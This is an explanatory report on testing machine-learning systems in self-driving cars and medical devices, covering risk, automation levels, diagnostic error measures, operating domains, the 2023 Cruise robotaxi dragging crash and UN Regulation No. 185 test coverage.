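# Testing safety-critical AI under diverse operating conditions: autonomous vehicles and medical devices

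## How small faults cause serious injuries, and what it means to test across conditions

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Reactor controls and railway signals are long-standing examples. Newer ones include vehicles that do some or all of their own driving and medical devices that use artificial intelligence to read scans, raise alarms or set doses. Many of these newer products rely on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from many examples. Developers use it because nobody can write down rules for telling a pedestrian from a shadow or a diseased retina from a healthy one. The drawback is that developers can't tell from the code what the program will do with an input unlike its examples.

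Much of the evidence that such a product is safe therefore has to come from testing, but no test programme can cover every condition the product may encounter. In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis from TU Dortmund, Zhu (2025) argues that automated driving, unlike reactor control and rail signalling, takes place in an open environment with no limit to the situations a car may encounter. Medical devices have a similar problem because they are used with patients, scanners and hospital routines that their developers never saw.

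### Risk and the size of an error

Engineers usually define risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. This definition appears in the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971. The same wording is used outside medicine, in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary. Neither source gives a formula for combining probability and severity, so somebody has to judge whether a device that bruises one patient in a hundred is worse than one that kills one in a million. ISO 14971 leaves that judgement to the manufacturer, who must set objective criteria for acceptable risk because the standard does not specify acceptable levels.

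An error causes an injury only if other things also happen. Software that detects pedestrians late is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. It hurts nobody on an empty road, but it creates a hazardous situation when someone steps off the kerb, and harm follows if nothing corrects the error in time. This sequence does not depend directly on the size of the error. A delay of a few camera frames, or a loss of a few points of accuracy, can do great harm if there is little time to correct it, no human is ready to step in, the output looks normal, or thousands of copies of the software share it.

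### Half a second at 30 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) on a dry road where it can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian steps out at exactly the distance the car needs to stop, but braking starts half a second late.

1. From speed *v*, with constant braking *a*, a car stops in *v*²/2*a*. Here that is 13.4² ÷ 14 = 12.83 m, which is also the distance to the pedestrian.
2. During the half-second delay the car covers 13.4 × 0.5 = 6.70 m at full speed.
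3. That leaves 12.83 − 6.70 = 6.13 m for braking.
4. The square of the speed at impact is 13.4² − (2 × 7 × 6.13) = 93.8, so the speed is 9.7 m/s, or about 22 mph.

The car has used more than half of the distance and still has just over half of its kinetic energy. Combining steps 1 to 4 gives an impact speed equal to the square root of 2*avt*, where *t* is the delay. Because of the square root, the earliest part of the delay adds the most to the impact speed.

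| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 mph |
| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 10 mph |
| 0.25 s | 3.4 m | 15 mph |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 22 mph |
| 0.96 s | 12.8 m | 30 mph |

At ten camera frames a second, half a second is five frames. A test that records only whether the software found the pedestrian would count this run as a success.

Other conditions add to the damage. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s², the same car at the same distance hits the pedestrian at 16 mph with no delay and at 24 mph with the half-second delay. An engineer who tested the software's reaction time on a dry track and the brakes separately on a wet one would have measured the delay and the braking rate, but would not have observed the 24 mph collision they cause together.

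### Who is ready to step in

A person watching the road can sometimes make up for a late or missing detection, but whether anyone is responsible for watching depends on the type of system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, which differ in who drives and who performs the fallback. The fallback is what happens when the system cannot continue safely, such as stopping at the roadside or handing over to a human. Levels 1 to 4 work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the maker designed the system.

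| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over at once when necessary |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving within its ODD | Need not supervise, but must take over on request or after an evident vehicle failure |
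| 4, high automation | Does all the driving and the fallback within its ODD | Has no duty to drive or take over |
| 5, full automation | Does both wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Has no duty to drive or take over |

Levels 1 and 2 are commonly called driver assistance, though SAE's term is "driver support". A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), because it does the whole driving task while engaged. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

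SAE assigns these roles according to the system's design, not the driver's conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 still has the role of driver. In October 2025, a Changan car with driver assistance switched on ran into the back of a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in China's Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the car had failed to detect the trailer. A car travelling at 100 km/h would cover about 360 metres in that time. Investigators named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. That finding is consistent with the SAE roles, but it also shows how little protection a nominal supervisor may offer. Many people now have this role. Global Times' *China releases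 mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* gives a ministry figure of 70.5% for the penetration of Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles.

At Level 3 the human does not have to watch the road, but must respond to a request from the system or to an evident vehicle failure, such as a tyre blow-out that pulls the car to one side. If the software overlooks a pedestrian, the human receives neither signal. Even when the system recognises a problem, the handover takes time. In one of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails and the ADS requests a takeover, then slows down but keeps driving for several seconds until the human responds. A handover that long cannot protect a pedestrian whom the software detects late, since the car in the braking example needs only 1.9 seconds to stop completely.

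Driverless Level 4 cars may have remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not drive it. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and clears the car to continue. The assistant can help because the car has already stopped, so this would not help a car that mistook a solid object for a bag and kept going.

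Medical devices also vary in how closely people supervise them. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside the software is much like a Level 2 driver, with the same temptation to stop checking. A device that adjusts a sleeping patient's dose may have nobody watching it.

### Fifty more missed cases

Unlike a car that brakes late, a diagnostic device that makes an error may leave no visible evidence, because an incorrect "no disease" result looks exactly like a correct one.

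Two measures describe such errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 (5%) are ill. With a sensitivity of 90%, the test finds 450 of them and misses 50. If sensitivity falls by ten percentage points, to 80%, it finds 400 and misses 100, so twice as many ill people are falsely reassured.

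The clinic would have trouble noticing this fall in sensitivity. Suppose specificity stays at 90%, so the test wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy people both before and after the fall. The number of people flagged drops from 1,400 to 1,350, a change that a busy clinic might easily put down to chance. Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, slips from 90% to 89.5%. Even a deliberate check might not confirm the fall. If doctors re-examined 500 of the people the test had cleared, they would expect to find about three missed cases before the fall and about six after it, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

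Most such devices compute a score and flag everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity, so a developer can make either figure look good by moving the threshold. Developers therefore often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every ill person scores higher than every healthy one.

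Because the AUC measures only ranking, it can hide a serious failure. If a new hospital recorded its data differently and every patient's score came out at half its former value, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUC. But if the staff still used the old threshold, many ill patients would now fall below it. Readers of an accuracy claim therefore need the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, as well as the AUC.

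The damage also grows with the number of copies of the software in use. If 100 hospitals each screen 10,000 such people with the same software, the ten-point fall produces 5,000 extra missed cases. Similarly, suppose driving software always mishandles a situation that occurs once in a million miles. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year will encounter it about 100 times. Ten thousand people who each drive 10,000 miles a year would together encounter it just as often, but they would not all make the same mistake.

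Shared software also has an advantage, since one update can correct every copy. But an update can also put a new fault into every copy, and it changes what testers have to look for. Zhu gives the example of a car that takes traffic signs from a digital map, so stickers on the signs cannot confuse it. If a new release adds sign recognition by camera, stickers can confuse the car, and testers need a set of tests that was unnecessary before the update.

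### The conditions a product is meant for

Before testing a product across conditions, its maker must specify those conditions. For a driving system, they are called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE's definition covers weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road characteristics, and its examples include a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Each driving feature has a single ODD with many variables, and it works as designed only when all of them meet the design criteria at once. The maker sets the ODD's limits, sometimes for commercial as well as technical reasons.

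The boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) can be blurred in practice. SAE describes a Level 3 highway system that requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system keeps driving by other means, such as following the vehicle ahead. When they disappear for longer, it requests that the driver take over. Testers therefore have to examine how such a system behaves near the edge of the ODD as well as inside it.

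The nearest medical counterpart is intended use, which ISO 14971 defines as the use that the manufacturer sets out in its specifications, instructions and other information. It typically includes the medical indication, patients, part of the body, user and setting.

Comparing a medical device's intended use to a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is useful, but they differ in important ways. Intended use includes a purpose, whereas an ODD describes only conditions. For example, software authorised to help a specialist confirm a diagnosis is outside its intended use if a clinic relies on it to rule the disease out, even when the patients and the camera are the same.

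Cars and medical devices also differ in how their operating limits are enforced. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. A medical device may check a few things, such as image quality, but much of its intended use exists only as written instructions that people must follow. A car's sensors can detect rain, but an X-ray may not show a patient's earlier treatment. A doctor may also have good reason to use a device on a patient whom its instructions do not describe. ISO 14971 excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, some of which only a qualified practitioner can make. In terms of enforcement, a medical device is therefore closer to Level 1 or 2 driver assistance, which SAE does not expect to enforce its own ODD, than to a driverless car.

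### Broken parts and missing conditions

A product can fail within its stated conditions because a part breaks or the software departs from its design. It can also fail when everything works as designed, if the design did not allow for a situation the product encounters.

Zhu gives two examples of conditions that mislead working equipment: water on a tunnel floor that looks like a collapsed road, and a guardrail that casts strips of light resembling lane markings onto the lane. The usual engineering defences are weak against such problems. Self-diagnosis can often detect a dead sensor, but here the sensors are working. A backup computer can take over from a failed one, but if it runs the same software on the same image, it will make the same mistake.

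For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that are unsafe even without a fault. The causes it lists include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions. ISO notes that these causes matter particularly where a system uses machine learning. It acknowledges that one could call an inadequate design a systematic fault, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. These remedies range from specification and testing to monitoring vehicles in use.

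ISO 14971 gives medical device makers, including software makers, a single process for all hazards, from a broken cable to an unsuitable algorithm. Manufacturers identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and check throughout the product's life that the controls work.

In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 plan for doctoral research, Rabe argues that both road-vehicle standards lack rules for the datasets that machine learning depends on. This is a considerable gap because choosing the examples is a large part of designing such software.

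### Checking the design and checking the world

The same distinction applies to testing. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether a product that does so is safe and useful to the people it affects. Zhu gives the example of a rule that a car must pass cyclists at a distance of at least 1.5 metres. Verification should catch a car that passes at 1.2 metres. A car that passes at 1.6 metres, but so fast that the cyclist feels in danger, has obeyed an inadequate rule, which is a matter for validation. Medical researchers also use the term "external validation" for testing a model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it.

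They need it because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a clinic buys a new camera or a fleet moves from a dry city to a snowy one. Sometimes the mix of cases changes. If only 1% of the people in the screening example were ill, a test with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity would find 90 cases among 1,080 people flagged. About one in twelve alarms would be correct, compared with about one in three before. The meaning of an input can also change, as when a new treatment makes a laboratory value that once indicated danger much less worrying. A good test result is evidence about the conditions tested, so someone has to show that the new conditions are similar enough for it to apply.

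Coverage is an estimate of how much of the range of operating conditions a set of tests exercises. Engineers have several coverage measures for traffic scenarios, so a coverage figure means little unless the measure is stated. Rabe proposes treating the ODD as a set of scenarios and checking whether a dataset includes every scenario, has enough data for each, and represents the ODD without bias overall. The proposal has not yet been evaluated on established driving datasets. Even a perfect score would apply only to the listed scenarios, because a situation missing from the list would not lower it.

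Ten conditions, such as light, rain, road surface and traffic density, with five settings each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. Rabe's method would remove the many that are impossible or irrelevant, but far too many would remain to test on a track. Driving until they occur is not practical either, because encountering rare events takes an enormous number of miles.

Zhu's alternative is to have experts identify conditions likely to cause trouble and place each one in many different scenarios. For instance, a stationary vehicle with its hazard lights on matters when a car is following a lane, turning at a junction or entering a tunnel. This focuses testing where failures seem most likely, which is sensible with a limited budget. However, someone must first have thought of the condition or encountered it on a test drive, so even a well-planned programme can miss the conditions nobody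 thought of, which is the coverage gap that worries engineers most.

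## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a collision the car misread

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured but survived, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

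The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautioned that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both reports and adds the safety lessons that were outside their scope.

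Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash. The crash is therefore an example of the problem ISO 21448 addresses, in which a function is unsafe even though nothing has broken.

### From the crosswalk to the impact

The robotaxi and a Nissan waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both started across the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her. Koopman read the first two speeds from a graph, and the other figures are Exponent's.

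| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
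| +1.78 s | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 s | Robotaxi sets off again | Rises to 7.7 mph at most |
| +8.8 s | Robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute before these events. The car sped up while she crossed its lane because the software correctly predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The extra speed mattered because at 13.5 mph the car would have needed only about 54% of the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph.

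About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. However, the software checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely if it had requested the brakes by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact. It requested them about half a second later. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with its own figures, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

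A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. According to Exponent, people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed more than a second to stop. Koopman objects that Exponent applies inconsistent standards. It accepts the software's confident prediction as a reason to accelerate towards a pedestrian, then excuses the late braking because a person could not have done better.

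### A front impact recorded as a side impact

After a collision, Cruise's software had to choose between staying put and pulling over. It did so by estimating how severe the collision was, based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It inferred the point of impact from where it had been tracking the object just before contact.

By then the pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors used to track her. The lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over. It would have made an emergency stop if it had recorded a frontal impact.

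The software classified the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Exponent concluded that this did not affect the car's response after the collision, because the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian. The car pulled over even though, under those rules, it might have just hit a person.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent's account implies that with a correct map the car would probably have stayed still, even though the software had misidentified the location of the impact.

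The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then moved for seven seconds. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion until a wheel spun. The difference in wheel speeds then triggered a response meant for mechanical trouble, which stopped the car. Quinn Emanuel reported that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

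Three events could have injured her: the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi hit her and ran over her with a front wheel, and the robotaxi then dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's cars, wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the last manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, but did not try to apportion her injuries among the three events. Koopman goes further, arguing that the dragging undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, which supports Koopman's view but does not show how much harm the dragging added.

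### Why the car was built to pull over

Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its cars manoeuvred after a collision to minimise safety risks and disruption. Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a live lane can cause a second collision or block an ambulance, so after a minor collision such as a scraped door, it makes sense to move the car to the edge of the road.

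Cruise may have had a further reason to clear lanes quickly. Its cars had repeatedly obstructed San Francisco's emergency crews, and in August 2023 a long line of them stopped and clogged streets in North Beach. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents influenced the design, though he offers no direct evidence.

Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught against it. The software has to establish this just after an impact, when the people at risk are closest to the car and hardest for its sensors to detect. When the software is unsure, staying put is the better choice, because moving could drag someone along the road, whereas staying put unnecessarily only blocks a lane for a while.

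Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood. Waiting would have kept the car still while somebody looked, but a human check might still have failed, since Quinn Emanuel found that Remote Assistance had called the crash a "minor collision".

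### What Cruise disclosed, and how the business ended

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, but did not mention the dragging to either.

The accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. According to the California DMV, the video it saw ended at the car's first stop, and it learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have obscured the crucial part. It also concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators and could not determine conclusively which video the DMV saw, so its account does not settle the matter. It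 did fault Cruise for expecting the video to be enough without an explanation.

Cruise gave journalists less information. It showed them a clip that ended around the moment of impact and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. It kept telling them this after senior communications staff knew that the car had moved again.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for commercial service because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. A companion order suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing (California DMV, 2023). Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later and recalled the collision-detection software in early November. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units. The remedy was a software update that, according to the company, would have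 kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA later penalized Cruise for incomplete crash reports, two of which had omitted the dragging. The penalty was $1.5 million, according to Chapman's *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (2024). By the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ended its business operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

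### How rare, and how foreseeable

In a statement quoted by CBS News, Cruise called the crash an "extremely rare event". Its chief executive reportedly called it an "edge case" and decided against grounding the fleet the next day, citing the cars' overall safety record. The company also said it was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted five collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, three of which caused injury. That seems to conflict with the company's claim, though some of the collisions may have happened outside those five million miles.

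Cruise estimated in its recall report that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its 950 cars had each driven 30,000 miles a year, or 28.5 million miles in all, the fleet would have had such a collision between once every four months and once every three and a half years. Cruise was planning to expand to other cities, and a larger fleet would have had these collisions more often.

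The company's record also fits the worse end of its estimate better, though a single crash is not enough to determine the rate. If these collisions occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/*r*), where *r* is the average number of miles between them. For five million miles, this gives 39% if *r* is 10 million and 5% if *r* is 100 million.

Whether the crash was foreseeable depends on how narrowly one describes it. Few engineers would have anticipated a pedestrian who stops in the next lane, tumbles over the roof of a Nissan and lands face down in front of a robotaxi. Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking her through such a sequence as an "insane hypothetical". But by Cruise's own description, the defect required only a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which could equally happen to someone who had tripped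 or fallen off a bicycle.

The software also had an emergency stop for more severe collisions, so its designers had foreseen that a car might need to stay exactly where it was after hitting someone. But they had not ensured that the car would stay there if the software got the person's location wrong.

Rarity is a reasonable defence of the first impact, which many human drivers would not have avoided either, but a poor defence of the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A manufacturer might tolerate a rare but severe hazard if removing it were very difficult, but Cruise had an update running on its supervised test cars within about a month.

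### Tests that continue after the impact

A collision-avoidance test can end once the car hits or misses the dummy. This fault appeared only after the impact, so Cruise could have run thousands of such pedestrian tests without finding it.

The simplest useful test needs no second vehicle. Testers could lay a dummy in the car's path with one leg raised, let the car hit it at low speed, and record what the car does for the next ten seconds. Varying the dummy's posture and position would show when the lidar stops detecting it and when the software mistakes a frontal impact for a side impact. Testers could also place a dummy under a stationary car and check whether the software lets the car pull away.

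Engineers can also test the software by giving it false information, such as a wrong impact location and a wrong lane edge. They need to test both errors together, as with late braking on a wet road, because the wrong impact location might have done no harm if the map had been correct.

Testing the events before the impact requires a second vehicle, which hits a pedestrian in a neighbouring lane. The car under test has to slow down before anyone enters its own lane. Simulation suits this test because nobody can stage hundreds of these collisions on a track. But the simulator must reproduce the blind areas around the car's bumper, or the software will receive sensor data that the real car would not have.

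Cruise had at least some of the means to test what happens after a collision. After the crash, it spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances to estimate how often such a collision could recur. The main thing missing before the crash seems to have been the decision to test post-collision behavior.

ISO 21448, published the year before the crash, already covered this kind of failure in general terms. The later UN Regulation No. 185 sets fallback requirements for driverless cars, and California gained the power in 2026 to restrict part of an operation without suspending all of it. However, a general duty to reach a safe stop would not have exposed this fault, because Cruise's car stopped and then moved off to find a better place. A rule covering this case would have to state what a car must establish before it moves again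 after an impact, and its tests would have to include a person under the car.

The DMV asked Cruise for something close to this. Before the DMV would consider lifting the suspension, Cruise had to show how it had tested its changes and analyse whether moving again after a complete stop posed an unreasonable risk. These requirements applied only to Cruise.

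## UN Regulation No. 185: what a driverless car must be tested on

After the San Francisco crash, California asked one company to show how it had tested its software. UN Regulation No. 185 requires broader evidence of testing from every manufacturer that seeks approval under it. The regulation covers automated driving systems (ADS) at Levels 3 to 5, so some of the vehicles will still have a human who must take over on request. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 171, covers driver assistance.

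The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. There is no fixed list of manoeuvres to pass. The manufacturer decides what to test and justifies the choice, and an approval authority judges the justification.

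### Its legal position

The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for two texts with closely matching technical requirements, each under a different treaty. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members can recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which leaves each signatory to bring the rules into its own law. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

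That vote established the global technical regulation immediately, but Regulation No. 185 must first go through an objection period. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It enters into force on the day of adoption, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of about one month, but the treaty notice is more authoritative.

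After entry into force, national authorities must still issue approvals before any driverless car can go on the road, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They may have to begin without finished guidance, because the drafters plan to adopt their document on how to interpret the two texts only in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### The case a manufacturer has to make

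The central document is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft global text by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with requiring every vehicle to reach a single performance figure.

The Cruise crash shows how such an argument can go wrong. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car comes to a safe stop after a minor collision. It argues that the car leaves the traffic lane, and cites a thousand successful pull-overs as evidence. All of that may be true, but the argument relies on an unstated assumption that the software correctly identifies what the car hit and where. An assessor who looks only at the pull-overs will find nothing wrong. A written argument is useful because somebody can read it and question that assumption.

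The regulation sets the required level of safety by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. A proposal for the guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore make different assumptions about how such a driver would behave, much as Exponent and Koopman did after the Cruise crash.

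Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, checks changes and responds to incidents throughout the product's life. Test results describe only one version of the software, and the company will keep changing it, so the audit is the regulation's main protection against a careless update.

How much protection it gives will depend on what auditors look for. They can confirm that a communication channel exists more easily than that people use it to pass on bad news. Two drafting proposals from July 2026, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the guidance focus on whether training plans and communication channels exist. One would remove a sentence about "effective" channels, and the other would remove the expectation that a company actively develops its staff's competence.

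Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) suggests that they use the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case to help choose scenarios. These are sensible places to start, but an assessor who used nothing else would miss whatever the manufacturer had missed. British experts reported in September 2026 that some of the text's requirements had no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions matched no requirement.

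### From a description to a test run

A scenario is a described traffic situation with parameters that testers can vary. The regulation's wording on scenarios appears in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so its clause quotations are more useful than its comments on them. Manufacturers must document how they identify and generate scenarios, drawing on recorded data, expert knowledge and random variation. They must cover three types of situation:

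- nominal, meaning ordinary driving;
- critical, where the vehicle must act promptly to avoid a crash or reduce its severity;
- failure, where a fault such as a dead sensor compromises the system's ability to drive.

An ISO standard, published in Britain as BSI's *Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, covers how to turn a scenario into a test case. A test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform to run on and an expected result. The table shows this process for one invented example.

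| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Described situation | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car |
| Parameter ranges | Gap of 5 to 45 m, speed difference of 0 to 20 m/s, braking of 4 to 7 m/s² depending on the road surface |
| Concrete values | Gap of 20 m, speed difference of 12 m/s, braking of 6 m/s² |
| Simulated run | The software starts braking half a second after the other car moves in |
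| Pass criterion | No contact, with at least 1 m to spare |

If the other car holds its speed, the automated car closes the gap by *dt* + *d*²/(2*a*), where *d* is the speed difference, *t* the delay and *a* the braking rate. Here that is (12 × 0.5) + (144 ÷ 12) = 18 m, which leaves 2 m of the 20 m gap, so the car passes the test. Testers could turn this critical situation into a failure situation by switching off a sensor. If that increased the delay to one second, the car would need 24 m and would hit the vehicle in front.

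The pass criterion is harder to set than the other values. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². It now needs 20.4 m and hits the other car at a relative speed of 2 m/s, or about 4 mph. A human with the same brakes and a one-second reaction time would need 26.4 m and would hit harder. Whether this run is a failure depends on how early the comparison with a human starts. The software does well if it starts when the other car crosses the line, but a careful driver might have noticed that car drifting towards the lane and eased off before then.

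### The arithmetic of combinations

The cut-in example has three parameters, but a real operational design domain (ODD) has many more. Even ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, which would take about 186 years to run on a track at ten minutes each.

Pairwise testing makes this manageable by requiring the tests to cover every pair of values at least once, rather than every full combination. For example, at least one test must combine heavy rain with darkness, and at least one must combine darkness with a worn road surface, but the same test doesn't have to include both pairs.

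1. Ten attributes form (10 × 9) ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of attributes.
2. Each pair of attributes has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 45 × 25 = 1,125 in all.
3. One test gives every attribute a value, so it covers 45 of these pairs at once.
4. The minimum is therefore 1,125 ÷ 45 = 25 tests. With ten attributes some repetition is unavoidable, but a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

This saves many tests and works well for faults that need only one or two conditions, but it is much less effective for faults that need three. Ten attributes have 120 sets of three, each with 125 combinations of values, which makes 15,000 combinations. A set of 40 tests can include at most 40 × 120 = 4,800 of them, or 32%, so it would probably miss a fault that appears only in heavy rain, in the dark and behind a lorry. Covering all the combinations for every set of three attributes takes at least 125 tests,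 and for every set of four at least 625.

More tests don't fix the other weaknesses. If the five values for rain include 10 and 50 millimetres an hour but nothing in between, the tests will miss a fault that appears only at 25. The order of events can also matter, because a pedestrian who falls and then disappears from view is a different problem from one who was never visible. And the method combines only the attributes that somebody has listed. A pairwise set would have combined the two errors in the Cruise crash, the wrong impact location and the wrong lane edge, if an engineer had thought to include both.

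Full coverage is therefore less impressive when the list of attributes is short. With simulated runs of 30 seconds each, 1,000 computers could run all 9,765,625 combinations in about three and a half days. The manufacturer could then truthfully claim 100% coverage, but only of ten attributes at five values each. With twenty attributes, the same computers would need about 90,000 years.

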